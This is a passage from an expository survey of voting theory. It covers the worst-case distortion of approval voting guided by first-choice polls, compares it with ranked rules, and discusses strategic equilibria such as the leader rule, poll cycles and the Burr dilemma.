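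Even with longer ballots, if each voter ranks a fixed number ℓ of the *m* candidates, Sun and Zhu show that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2*m*/ℓ − 1. Every candidate, including the winner, may appear on just a fraction *t* = ℓ/*m* of the ballots. The other candidates and the voters who left the winner out may all be in one place, with the voters who ranked the winner halfway between that place and the winner. The voters' total distance to the winner is then 2/*t* − 1 times their total distance to any other candidate. To keep the loss below a fixed number however many candidates run, voters need to know something about one another.

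### Letting a poll set the cutoff

Frank and Peters use a simple and familiar kind of information, the candidates' shares of first choices. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The organizers publish a poll showing the share of voters who rank each candidate first.
2. Each voter approves candidates from the top of their ranking down, stopping as soon as the approved candidates together hold at least a share *k* of first choices.
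3. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

Every ballot is sincere, but voters approve different numbers of candidates. A voter whose favorite is popular may approve only that candidate, while one who likes minor candidates has to approve candidates further down their ranking.

In the running example, first choices are 40 percent for A, 22 percent for B and 38 percent for C. With *k* = 1/2, no candidate reaches the threshold alone, but any two together do. Every voter therefore marks two names, and B wins with 100 votes, as before. No voter has to estimate a utility or guess which races will be close.

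If all voters follow the protocol and the poll is accurate, Frank and Peters prove that the distortion is at most

max((2 − *k*)/*k*, (3 − *k*)/(1 − *k*)).

The bound equals 19 at *k* = 0.1, 5 at *k* = 0.5 and 11 at *k* = 0.8. As *k* rises, the first expression falls and the second grows, so the bound is lowest where the two are equal, at *k* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The distortion there is 2 + √5, or about 4.24, for any number of candidates.

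The proof compares the winner, W, with an arbitrary rival, R, and attributes the extra distance from electing W instead of R to voters who are far from R. Here *d*(*i*, W) is the distance between voter *i* and W.

1. W has approvals from at least a share *k* of voters. To see this, average all the candidates' approval shares, weighting each candidate by his or her share of first choices. Every ballot contributes at least *k* to this average, and the highest share cannot be below the average.
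2. Suppose voter *i* likes W at least as much as some candidate *c*, and voter *j* likes *c* at least as much as R. Going from *i* to *c* by way of R and *j* gives *d*(*i*, W) ≤ *d*(*i*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*i*, R) + 2*d*(*j*, R). The extra distance for *i* is therefore at most twice *j*'s distance from R, and the proof charges it to *j*. The same link also gives *d*(*j*, W) ≤ 3*d*(*j*, R) + 2*d*(*i*, R).
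3. Voters who approve W but not R prefer W, so they have no extra cost. Voters who approve R but not W can charge any of them, taking W itself as *c*. Since W won, the second group is no larger than the first.
4. A voter who approves both ranks fewer than a share *k* of first choices above W, since otherwise he or she would have stopped earlier. More than a share 1 − *k* of voters therefore have a favorite whom this voter likes no better than W. The voter can charge any of them, with their favorite as *c*.
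5. For a voter who approves neither, the approved candidates hold at least a share *k* of first choices. The candidates whom any supporter of W likes no better than W hold more than 1 − *k*. The two sets must overlap, and a candidate in both serves as *c*, so the second inequality in step 2 limits this voter's cost.

Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then implies that the charges can be divided among the voters so that no voter's share is too large. Adding up the shares gives the bound.

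The bound is tight for every *k*, and the worst cases resemble those for a common radius. If *k* is low, W can win with little more than a share *k* of the approvals while the other voters, who all share one position, divide theirs among many candidates. If *k* is high, nearly everyone may approve both R and a much worse candidate, who wins by one vote. Frank and Peters also prove that no other sincere protocol based on such polls can do better than 2 + √5 if voters in equivalent positions must mark the same number of names. When all candidates have equal shares of first choices, the poll gives voters no reason to distinguish between them, so everyone marks the same number of names and both kinds of failure are possible again.

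Bucklin's rule, a related method, uses rankings to choose the cutoff during the count. Officials count first choices, then first and second choices together, and so on until some candidate has a majority. Frank and Peters use the same proof to show that the rule's distortion is at most 5. The rule needs no poll, but voters have to submit rankings.

### Polling errors and disobedient voters

The guarantee also survives moderate polling errors. For each voter, consider the candidates from the top of the ranking down to any given point, and compare their combined share in the poll with their true share. If no such comparison is off by more than ε, the distortion is at most

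max((2 − *k*)/*k*, (3 − *k* − ε)/(1 − *k* − ε)).

With *k* = 0.382 and an error of five percentage points, the bound rises from 4.24 to about 4.52. For an electorate of a million with five candidates, a random poll of about 3,800 people is enough to keep the error within five points 95 percent of the time, according to Frank and Peters's sample-size formula. The formula assumes that respondents answer honestly.

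A stable guarantee does not mean a stable winner. In the running electorate, small changes in *k* are enough to elect someone else.

| *k* | Who marks two names | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | B's supporters only | 54 | 22 | 46 | A |
| 0.382 | B's and C's supporters | 54 | 60 | 46 | B |
| 0.5 | Everyone | 54 | 100 | 46 | B |

C has 38 percent of first choices, which is just enough for C's supporters to leave B unmarked at *k* = 0.38 but not at *k* = 0.382. At the higher value, a single supporter of A can change the result by falsely naming C in the poll. A and C then each appear to have 39 percent, so C's supporters no longer mark B. A wins, even though the poll is off by only one percentage point and the bound on distortion rises only to 4.29.

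Voters can also ignore the protocol when they mark their ballots. With *k* = 1/2, the supporters of A and C have to approve B, their second choice. If at least 47 of these 78 voters mark only their favorite, A wins. Their ballots are still sincere, so officials could not tell whether they disobeyed or honestly disapproved of B. Frank and Peters acknowledge that voters can gain by deviating in either round, and leave open how much damage this does. Their theorem therefore describes the result of a coordinated procedure, not the likely behavior of voters who read polls and may change their cutoffs for different reasons.

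### What rankings can guarantee

Rules based on rankings do better in the worst case. The best possible distortion for a deterministic rule of this kind is 3, and an example with two candidates shows that it cannot be lower. Suppose 50 voters prefer X, 50 prefer Y, and the rule elects X. Y's supporters may stand at Y and X's supporters halfway between the two. If the candidates are 10 apart, the voters' total distance is 750 from X and 250 from Y, a ratio of 3.

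A Condorcet winner's total distance from the voters is always at most three times the best candidate's. Let *n* be the number of voters and *D* the distance between the Condorcet winner and the best candidate. At least half the voters prefer the Condorcet winner, so each of them is at least *D*/2 from the best candidate. The best candidate's total is therefore at least *nD*/4. Electing the Condorcet winner instead increases the distance only for the other voters, by at most *D* each, or *nD*/2 in total. This increase is at most twice the best candidate's total, so the ratio is at most 3.

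The difficult case is an electorate with no Condorcet winner. After several partial results, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule in 2020 that always achieves 3. Plurality Veto, a simpler rule with the same guarantee, gives each candidate one point for every first choice. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have any, and the last candidate with points wins. In the running example, B wins whatever the order of the voters, because A and C each start with fewer points than there are voters who rank them last (40 points and 46 voters for A, 38 points and 54 voters for C).

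Other rules fall between these results and those for approval voting. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most two-way contests, has a distortion of 5. Plurality voting and Borda's method both have a distortion of 2*m* − 1, which exceeds 4.24 with three or more candidates. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, studied deterministic rules that use only the totals of two-way votes. They found one with a distortion of at most 3.9312 and proved that no such rule can have a distortion below 3.1128. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) improves on these results.

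Approval voting with a poll therefore has a weaker guarantee but simpler ballots. Voters do not have to rank the candidates they approve or the ones they reject. Frank and Peters show that the number of comparisons each voter makes grows in proportion to the number of candidates, *m*, whereas ranking all the candidates takes on the order of *m* log *m*. The poll adds a second round of questions, but many elections already have published polls.

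A lottery can reduce the expected loss below 3. Electing the favorite of a randomly chosen voter does so, but the improvement vanishes as the electorate grows. In the example with 50 voters on each side, a fair coin toss gives an expected ratio of 2. No rule can do better in that example, and other electorates raise the lower limit for randomized rules to about 2.1126. The best known guarantee was 2.753 until 2026, when it fell to 2.5. Shah (2026) then lowered it to 2.1441 in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, and Cai and colleagues lowered it to 2.1248, which is about 0.012 above the lower limit.

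The rule of Cai and colleagues generalizes an idea from game theory. In the game, one player draws several candidates from a lottery, an opponent names a challenger, and a randomly chosen voter picks a favorite among them. The voting rule draws the winner from the lottery that the first player would choose in equilibrium. This lottery may include many candidates, but Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that a lottery over only two can always do better than 3. Their proof guarantees only a tiny improvement, and no lottery over two candidates can guarantee better than 7/3. All these figures are averages, so the candidate who wins may be much worse.

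Approval ballots can also help a deterministic rule achieve a distortion below 3 if the organizers know the distances between the candidates, as they would for the library sites. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023), Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ask voters to approve every candidate who is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times as far away as their favorite. For each candidate, the rule adds up the distance to the nearest approved candidate on each ballot, and it elects the candidate with the smallest sum. Its distortion is at most 1 + √2. With these ballots alone, and no distances between candidates or rankings, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters.

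### Counting the voters who find the winner acceptable

Pierczyński and Skowron also propose a measure based on acceptability rather than distance. Each voter finds the candidates within some radius acceptable, and the best candidate is the one acceptable to the most voters. The loss, which they call acceptability-based distortion, is the share of voters who accept the best candidate minus the share who accept the winner. It ranges from 0 to 1. If voters approve exactly the candidates they find acceptable, approval voting has a loss of 0 by definition, so that result is not evidence in its favor.

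The measure is more informative about rules that use rankings, since rankings don't show which candidates a voter finds acceptable. In the earlier two-candidate example, 51 voters slightly prefer A to B but accept both, and 49 accept only B. A majority vote elects A, for a loss of 0.49. No deterministic rule based on rankings can guarantee a loss below about 1/2, even with two candidates, because the voters could have the same rankings if all 100 accepted A and only 49 accepted B.

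A Condorcet winner can also be a compromise whom nobody accepts. In another of Pierczyński and Skowron's examples, nearly half the voters accept only their favorite, X, and the rest accept only Y or only Z. Everyone ranks a fourth candidate second, and that candidate wins every two-way vote even though no voter finds them acceptable.

The loss can be greater when there is no Condorcet winner. The worst-case loss then depends on ℓ, the size of the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method, which resolve majority cycles by giving priority to larger majorities, have the smallest possible worst-case loss. The table compares them with other rules for *m* candidates.

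| Rule | Worst-case ratio of total distances | Worst-case loss of acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting and Borda's method | 2*m* − 1 | (*m* − 1)/*m* |
| Single transferable vote | at most of order log *m* | 1 − 1/2^(*m*−1) |
| Copeland | 5 | 1/2 if ℓ = 1, otherwise 1 |
| Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method | of order √*m* | 1/2 if ℓ = 1, otherwise (ℓ − 1)/ℓ |

Pierczyński and Skowron recommended Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method as good on both measures, but they took the distance-based distortion of both rules to be 5. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, showed that this distortion grows in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates, which weakens the recommendation when there are many.

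The two measures can also give different results for approval voting itself. In the example with *p* = 0.8, 80 voters accept O and 80 accept W, so electing W counts as no loss, although W's total distance is six times O's. Approval voting also loses its perfect score when voters tactically leave out acceptable candidates. If every voter in the running electorate accepts their top two candidates but approves only their favorite, A wins although 46 more voters accept B than A, a loss of 0.46. That is almost as large as the worst case for Ranked Pairs when there is a Condorcet winner, and Ranked Pairs would elect B in this electorate.

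## What happens when voters react to polls

If all 100 voters in the running example cast bullet votes, A gets 40 votes, C gets 38 and B gets 22. Suppose a newspaper publishes these figures as a poll before the election. C's supporters, who rank A last, see A narrowly ahead and have a reason to mark B as well. If they do, B takes the lead, and A's supporters have to reconsider their own ballots. To predict how such an electorate will vote, we need an equilibrium, which is a result that voters expect and that their best ballots, given this expectation, produce.

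### Expectations that confirm themselves

The standard definition, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no voter could do better by changing their own ballot alone. This rules out very little in a large election. Laslier notes in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006) that any result in which one candidate leads by three votes is a Nash equilibrium, since no single ballot can change it. For example, if all 100 voters mark only C, none of them can gain by switching alone.

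Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, proposed a more demanding definition of equilibrium. Voters act on their beliefs about how likely each close race is relative to the others, however small the chances are, and in equilibrium the election result must justify those beliefs. Myerson and Weber proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

Their ordering condition specifies which perceptions a result justifies. If one candidate is expected to finish ahead of another, a tie for first place between the stronger one and any third candidate must be far more likely than a tie between the weaker one and that third candidate. When the expected order is A, C, B, the pivot probabilities satisfy

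*p*(A, C) ≫ *p*(A, B) ≫ *p*(B, C),

where ≫ means "is very much larger than." Voters again ignore ties among three candidates.

Under plurality voting, the condition makes almost any expectation about the two front-runners self-fulfilling. If everyone expects a race between A and C, a vote for B seems wasted, so B's supporters divide between the other two, 14 for A and 8 for C, and A wins by 54 to 46. B gets no votes, which confirms the expectation. If everyone expects B to be a front-runner, B wins by 60 to 40 against A or by 62 to 38 against C. The same preferences therefore support three equilibria, and A wins in one of them even though B would beat either rival in a two-way vote.

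Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning that changes voters' preferences from campaigning that changes only their beliefs about who can win. In this electorate, A's campaign could win a plurality election just by persuading people that B has no chance. That would not be enough under approval voting, because voters can approve B and still vote in the race between A and C.

### The leader rule

Laslier derived a simple strategy for approval voting from a similar model, in which the electorate is very large and each mark has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. Suppose the expected scores are 60 percent for B, 40 for A and 38 for C. C can tie for first only if errors bring both rivals down to C's level. For C to tie with A, B must fall even further, below C. As the electorate grows, the probability of that tie becomes negligible compared with the probability of a tie between C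 and B.

For each candidate except the leader, the most likely tie is therefore with the leader, and for the leader it is with the runner-up. The sum that determines whether a mark is worth making reduces to a single comparison, and the voter's best ballot follows two instructions:

1. Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected leader.
2. Approve the leader as well if you prefer the leader to the main challenger.

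The article's published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009), named the strategy. To use it, voters need to know only who is first and second, not the size of the lead.

In the running example, the poll of bullet votes has A first and C second. A's supporters then mark only A. The 14 B > A > C voters mark B and A, the 8 B > C > A voters mark B and C, and C's supporters mark C and B. The next poll has B first and A second, so B's supporters mark only B, while C's supporters still mark both C and B to stop A.

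| Leader and challenger in the last poll | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 54 | 60 | 46 |
| B, then A | 40 | 60 | 38 |

The second row again has B first and A second, so no voter has a reason to change. The starting poll does not matter, because B leads after one round from any of the six possible orders of finish, including those with C, the Condorcet loser, in front.

B's victory follows from a theorem of Laslier's. The theorem assumes that all voters follow the leader rule and that the result has the leader and challenger they expected, with no tie for first or second place.

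1. A voter who prefers the leader to the challenger marks the leader but not the challenger. A voter with the opposite preference marks the challenger but not the leader. Their two scores are therefore the results of a two-way majority vote between them.
2. The leader has the higher score, so fewer than half the voters marked the challenger.
3. Voters mark any other candidate X exactly when they prefer X to the leader. X finished behind the challenger, so fewer than half the voters prefer X to the leader.

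The leader thus wins every two-way vote and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if a Condorcet winner exists and one rival gets more votes against that candidate than any other rival does, a poll with the Condorcet winner first and this rival second reproduces itself. No other poll without ties does. In the running example, B's score of 60 is its vote against A, A's score of 40 is its vote against B, and C's score of 38 is its vote against B.

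No group of voters can gain by changing its votes together, either. The 40 voters who prefer A to B already mark A and leave B out, so they can do nothing more to help A. If C's 38 supporters drop B, they elect A, their last choice. Kloeckner (2020), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, credits Brams and Sanver with the general result that a Condorcet winner can always win in an equilibrium where no group could gain by changing its votes.

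The winner in the theorem may not be the best candidate by total utility. The leader rule uses only rankings, so B wins even if A's and C's supporters value B at only 1. In that case A has the highest total, and the average rule elects A. Once voters know who is leading and respond in this way, approval voting loses the responsiveness to strong preferences that Brams, Fishburn and Merrill praised.

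### Wishful thinking and stubborn voters

The proof assumes that all voters expect the same leader and the same challenger. In the running example's equilibrium, only two votes separate A from C, so voters could easily disagree about who is second. Suppose everyone correctly expects B to lead, but each camp believes its own candidate is the main challenger. If all 100 voters follow the leader rule, A's supporters mark only A, C's supporters mark only C, and A wins with 40 votes to B's 22.

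Random errors would do less harm. If half of A's supporters and half of C's misidentified the challenger, or if each voter guessed, about 39 of these 78 people would mark B, and B would win with about 61 votes. A can win only if fewer than 19 of the 78 mark B, so the danger comes from errors that favor the voter's own candidate. Frank and Peters object more broadly to strategies based on front-runners, because identifying the front-runners requires assumptions about other voters' preferences and strategies. Their protocol needs only a poll of first choices.

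Laslier also assumes that each mark can go missing independently, so the errors largely cancel out in a large electorate. Most polling errors are not independent, because a biased sample or a late scandal affects many ballots at once. If voters are unsure of B's support by, say, ten points, and unsure of the other candidates' support too, several close races may be about equally likely. Voters then once more have to weigh how strongly they prefer one candidate to another, instead of following the leader rule.

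Some voters may refuse to support a candidate they dislike, whatever the polls show, and their refusal can elect the candidate they like least. If C's 38 supporters, who like A least, mark only C, repeated polls in the running electorate settle at 54 votes for A, 46 for C and 22 for B, whatever order the first poll shows.

Stubborn voters can also benefit, as in an example of Kloeckner's with twelve voters. Five mark only M, one marks only K, three rank K > L > M and three rank L > K > M. K is the Condorcet winner, and seven of the twelve put M last, counting the voter who likes only K. If the six voters with full rankings mark both K and L in a poll, the scores are 7 for K, 6 for L and 5 for M. Because M is now last, these six no longer see it as a threat and mark only their favorites in the next poll, which puts M ahead with 5 votes to K's 4 and L's 3. Seeing M ahead, they go back to marking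 both names. K therefore wins if the last poll before the election showed M ahead, and M wins if it showed K ahead, so the result depends on the number of polls.

### Polls that never settle

When no Condorcet winner exists, the theorem implies that no poll without ties can reproduce itself, so any equilibrium in Laslier's model must have a tie for first or second place. Laslier concludes that approval voting does not escape Condorcet's paradox. In another of Kloeckner's electorates, 10 voters rank K > L > M, 11 rank L > M > K and 12 rank M > K > L, so K beats L, L beats M and M beats K. If the first poll consists of bullet votes and everyone then follows the leader rule, the polls develop as follows.

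| Poll | K | L | M | Leader, then challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | M, then L |
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 12 | L, then M |
| 3 | 22 | 21 | 12 | K, then L |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 23 | M, then K |
| 5 | 10 | 21 | 23 | M, then L |

Poll 5 has the same leader and challenger as poll 1, so poll 6 repeats poll 2 and the cycle continues. Each candidate leads at some point, so the winner depends on when the election is held.

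More than half the voters mark a Condorcet winner in every round, because a majority prefers that candidate to any other leader or, when the Condorcet winner is leading, to the challenger. With three candidates, strict rankings and no ties, Kloeckner's paper proves that this majority support is enough for the polls to settle on the Condorcet winner. With four candidates, another candidate can get even more votes than the Condorcet winner in every round.

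Kloeckner constructed an example with seven groups of voters. A version with rounded numbers has 61 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | W > X > Y > Z |
| 10 | X > W > Y > Z |
| 10 | Y > W > Z > X |
| 10 | Z > W > X > Y |
| 10 | X > Y > W > Z |
| 10 | Y > Z > W > X |
| 10 | Z > X > W > Y |

W beats each rival by 31 to 30. The other three form a cycle, with large majorities preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the first poll has X ahead of W, the leader rule produces this sequence:

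| Leader and challenger in the last poll | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then W | 31 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Z, then W | 31 | 21 | 41 | 30 |
| Y, then W | 31 | 41 | 30 | 20 |

In the third row, X is ahead of W again. W always overtakes the previous leader, but the candidate whom large majorities prefer to that leader overtakes both the leader and W. Kloeckner's original version uses slightly unequal groups to avoid ties. It also has a stable poll with the Condorcet winner first, but more than two-thirds of the possible starting polls lead to the cycle. A single rigged poll could therefore prevent the Condorcet winner from winning, even if every later poll were accurate.

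Kloeckner proves that a cycle without ties continues even if some voters keep their old ballots after a poll, provided their share is small enough. In the twelve-voter example, the cycle continues when 85 percent of voters update their ballots after each poll.

To find out how common such failures are, Kloeckner generated 100,000 random electorates for each of several settings, with six candidates and 20 groups of voters. Among electorates with a Condorcet winner, the leader rule allowed a cycle or equilibrium that could elect someone else in 1.3 percent of cases when all rankings were equally likely. The figure was 0.2 to 0.3 percent when voters and candidates had positions in two or more dimensions. It was zero when they had positions on a line, where Kloeckner proves that polls always settle on the Condorcet winner. But when voters refused to approve any candidate below a personal limit,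 the figures rose to between 3 and 15 percent and were highest on the line. Whether polls lead to the Condorcet winner therefore depends more on whether voters will approve candidates they dislike than on whether strange rankings are absent.

Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, simulated a more gradual process with three candidates. Only some voters update their ballots after each poll, and they consider earlier polls as well as the latest. In 10,000 simulations, each with random preferences and a random first poll, approval voting elected the Condorcet winner 99.96 percent of the time when there was one. Plurality voting did so only 66.1 percent of the time, because voters often settled on the wrong pair of front-runners. Without a Condorcet winner, approval polls settled in 19.3 percent of cases. Approval voting kept its advantage over plurality when a fixed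 share of voters ignored strategy.

### Stable results that elect someone else

A Condorcet winner can also lose without a cycle. Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, found an equilibrium in which a candidate loses despite being the first choice of more than half the voters. The example is a large Poisson game, a model of elections developed by Myerson. Every ballot is recorded correctly, but the number of voters is drawn from a Poisson distribution.

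This kind of uncertainty can make P lose in the following electorate, which has an expected turnout of 1,000.

| Expected voters | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | P > Q > R | {P, Q} |
| 180 | Q > R > P | {Q} |
| 300 | R > Q > P | {R} |

P is the Condorcet winner, but Q wins with an expected 700 votes to P's 520 and R's 300. P's supporters could elect P by no longer approving Q, but none of them has a reason to do so alone.

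Every ballot that marks P also marks Q, so Q's lead over P is the number of people who mark only Q. About 180 of these people are expected to vote, and P and Q can finish within a vote of each other only if at most one does. The probability of that is about e⁻¹⁷⁵. A tie between Q and R is also extremely unlikely, but its probability is far greater, at about e⁻⁸⁸. For a supporter of P, the chance to stop R therefore matters more than the chance to help P beat Q, so marking Q as well is the best choice. Q's and R's supporters also care most about the race between Q and R, so they mark only their favorites.

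Under Laslier's assumptions, recording errors could let P gain on Q even though the same ballots mark both. P's supporters would respond to this result by dropping Q, while R's supporters would add Q to stop P. P would then win by 520 to 480. In both models the electorate is large and the chance of a tie is tiny, but the models differ in which tie is most likely.

The disagreement extends beyond this example. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, prove that in three-candidate Poisson games, every equilibrium that survives small errors in voters' beliefs violates Myerson and Weber's ordering condition. In the example, the most likely tie is between the candidates who finish first and last. The ordering condition is therefore a substantial assumption about how uncertainty arises, even though it looks like common sense.

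Bad equilibria seem to be rare in Poisson games too. Durand and colleagues showed in 2023 that when all six rankings of three candidates occur, a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one equilibrium. In some equilibria, as in the example with P, Q and R, ballots depend only on rankings. Only 0.1 percent of random electorates with a Condorcet winner had an equilibrium of this type that elected someone else. In other equilibria, some voters' ballots also depend on how much they like their second choice. The Condorcet winner wins all of these if second-choice values have the same distribution in every group and that distribution is symmetric about the midpoint.

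Small committees are less predictable. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005), in *Approval Voting: Three Examples*, assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Each voter discards dominated ballots, assumes that the others have done the same, and then discards any ballots that are now dominated. In one example, this leaves each of three voters with only one ballot.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
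|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Z is everyone's second choice and beats each rival head-to-head by two votes to one. But all three voters end up voting only for their favorites, so W, X and Y tie and Z gets no votes. If voter 1 also marked Z, the tie-breaking draw would be among four candidates instead of three, and voter 1's expected value would fall from 3.67 to 3.5. The other two voters face the same choice.

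This is a failure by Condorcet's standard but not by total utility. Z, the Condorcet winner, has the lowest total, 9. Each of the three voters values Z at 3 and the three-way draw at 3.67, so they all prefer the draw.

In another of their examples, two voters value three candidates at 3, 1 and 0, two at 0, 3 and 1, and two at 0, 1 and 3. The second candidate is the Condorcet winner and the first is the Condorcet loser. The same reasoning leads to bullet votes and a three-way tie, so the Condorcet loser is as likely to win as the Condorcet winner. Here the Condorcet winner also has the highest total utility, 10, compared with 8 for the third candidate and 6 for the Condorcet loser, so the result is poor by either standard.

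### Does strategy make voters dishonest?

Niemi complained in 1984 that multiple sincere ballots invite strategy, "driving the voter away from honest behavior." Voters who follow the leader rule do act strategically, changing their ballots in response to polls, and these changes can decide the election. But their ballots are always sincere, with the cutoff just above or just below the leader. Laslier's result about sincerity holds for any expected outcome without ties, whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium.

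Exceptions exist when there are four or more candidates and voters are uncertain in other ways. De Sinopoli and colleagues constructed one with these utilities:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1,000 | 867 | 866 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 115 | 1,000 | 0 | 35 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 35 | 115 | 1,000 |

In equilibrium, voter 1 marks W and Y but not X, even though voter 1 likes X slightly better than Y. Voter 2 marks X and adds W with probability 3/4, and voter 3 marks Z and adds Y with probability 3/4. Voters 2 and 3 decide independently, so voter 1 has four cases to consider.

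| Ballots of voters 2 and 3 | Probability | Result if voter 1 marks W and Y | Result if voter 1 marks W and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W, X} and {Y, Z} | 9/16 | W and Y tie | W and X tie |
| {X} and {Y, Z} | 3/16 | Y wins | X wins |
| {W, X} and {Z} | 3/16 | W wins | W and X tie |
| {X} and {Z} | 1/16 | all four tie | X wins |

The third case makes the insincere ballot attractive, because marking X would endanger W and marking Y would not. X, the Condorcet winner, wins this election with probability 1/64, while Y, the Condorcet loser, wins with probability 31/64. Under plurality voting with the same preferences, only one equilibrium passes the paper's game-theoretic test of stability, and X is certain to win in it.

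The example shows that strategic approval voters are not always sincere, and the equilibrium persists when the utilities change slightly. Yet voter 1 gains very little from insincerity. On a scale of 1,000, the insincere ballot {W, Y} has an expected value of about 917.4, compared with 917.0 for a sincere bullet vote.

Voters can also cast insincere ballots in equilibrium without gaining anything from them. *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting* (Babichenko and Schulman, 2018) gives an example in which two people choose among four options. One values them at 1, 0, 0.9 and 2/3, and the other at 0, 1, 0.9 and 2/3. If each marks their own favorite and the fourth option, the fourth wins, although both prefer the third. If only one of them also marked the third, the fourth would still win, so neither has a reason to add it. Adding it would do no harm either, and a small chance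 of accidental marks would be enough to make it worthwhile.

*The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a 2026 blog post, calls the situations in which a voter gains by skipping a better candidate "very contrived." That fits voter 1's position, which depends on exact probabilities that a voter in a public election could hardly know. Niemi's complaint is stronger if honesty means reporting which candidates one finds acceptable. In the running example's equilibrium, A's 40 supporters leave B unmarked even if they would be content with B, while C's 38 supporters mark B even if they find B barely tolerable. B's 60 votes therefore do not measure how many people find B acceptable.

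## A majority split between two similar candidates

The compromise candidate in the running example draws approvals from two opposed camps. In this section, two similar candidates compete for the same majority while a united minority backs a third. Supporters of the two similar candidates can approve both, but each group would rather approve only its favorite and have the other group approve both.

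Suppose 32 of 100 voters rank X > Y > Z, 28 rank Y > X > Z, and 40 want only Z. X is the Condorcet winner because it beats Y by 32 to 28 and Z by 60 to 40. Z is the Condorcet loser because it also loses to Y by 60 to 40.

### How many voters have to share

If every voter approves only their favorite, Z wins with 40 votes to X's 32 and Y's 28, although 60 voters like Z least. If all 60 of those voters approve both X and Y, the two tie at 60. If only Y's supporters approve both, X wins with 60 votes, ahead of Z with 40 and Y with 28.

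Let *a* be the fraction of Y's supporters who also approve X, and *b* the fraction of X's supporters who also approve Y. The scores are

X: 32 + 28*a*, Y: 28 + 32*b*, Z: 40.

Z wins outright if X and Y both stay below 40, which requires *a* < 2/7 and *b* < 3/8, that is, at most 7 sharers among Y's 28 supporters and at most 11 among X's 32. Nine sharers in Y's camp are enough to elect X, even if nobody in X's camp also approves Y. More may be necessary if the sharers come from both camps, but 21 are always enough to defeat Z. With 21 sharers, the 60 majority voters cast 81 votes for X and Y, so one of them must have at least 41.

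Z thus wins only if at least 21 voters in each of the other camps approve only their own favorite. If the same proportion of each camp approves both similar candidates, Z loses once that proportion exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent.

### A game of chicken

Suppose each majority voter values their favorite at 10, their second choice at 6 and Z at 0, and everyone in a camp votes the same way. The table gives the average value of the result to X's camp, then to Y's.

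| | Y's camp shares | Y's camp casts bullet votes |
|---|---|---|
| **X's camp shares** | X and Y tie: 8, 8 | Y wins: 6, 10 |
| **X's camp casts bullet votes** | X wins: 10, 6 | Z wins: 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but both crash if neither swerves. Here, each camp does best by casting bullet votes if it expects the other to share, and by sharing if it expects the other to cast bullet votes. The game has one equilibrium in which only X's camp shares and another in which only Y's camp does, and each camp prefers the one in which the other shares.

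In a third equilibrium, each camp decides at random and shares with probability 3/4. Both camps then refuse one time in 16, and Z wins. If the second choice is worth *v* instead of 6, the probability of sharing is 2*v*/(10 + *v*). Z wins about 0.3 percent of the time at *v* = 9 and 44 percent at *v* = 2. The risk is therefore small when voters in the majority see its two candidates as nearly interchangeable, and it grows as they like their second choice less.

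Real voters decide individually, but they face a similar conflict. If a supporter of X expects everyone in the majority to mark both X and Y, the only close race is between those two, so marking Y can only hurt X. If the voter expects few people to mark both, marking Y may help defeat Z, the main threat. Under the leader rule, polls can alternate between these two situations, as in Kloeckner's twelve-voter example. The polls can settle only if one camp keeps marking both candidates while the other does not.

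### The Burr dilemma

Political leaders can make this conflict worse. *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) names the problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the US presidential election of 1800. At the time, each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes, and the runner-up became vice president. Republican electors wanted Jefferson as president and Burr as vice president, but all of them voted for both. Each received 73 votes, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson.

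The Federalists had prepared for this problem by having one of their electors vote for John Jay instead of Charles Pinckney, so John Adams finished with 65 votes and Pinckney with 64. Four years earlier, so many Federalist electors had withheld their second vote from Adams's running mate that Jefferson, their opponent, finished second and became vice president.

Nagel argues that the tie of 1800 came from a tension within approval voting. Two candidates with the same supporters each get the most votes when all of those supporters approve both, so both have reason to ask for this in public. But it also produces a tie, so each has reason to ask some supporters privately for bullet votes, which approve only one candidate. The other camp may retaliate by doing the same, and if the leaders are ambitious and their blocs disciplined, the election can turn into a plurality contest.

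The election of 1800 fits this argument only in part. Each elector had to name exactly two people, so the rule was not approval voting, although an elector could waste one vote on someone with no chance. *"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, a summary on a website that promotes score voting, says the name is probably wrong because Jefferson and Burr still finished ahead of everyone else. The election of 1796 is closer to the feared outcome of a split majority losing, since withheld votes helped the other side.

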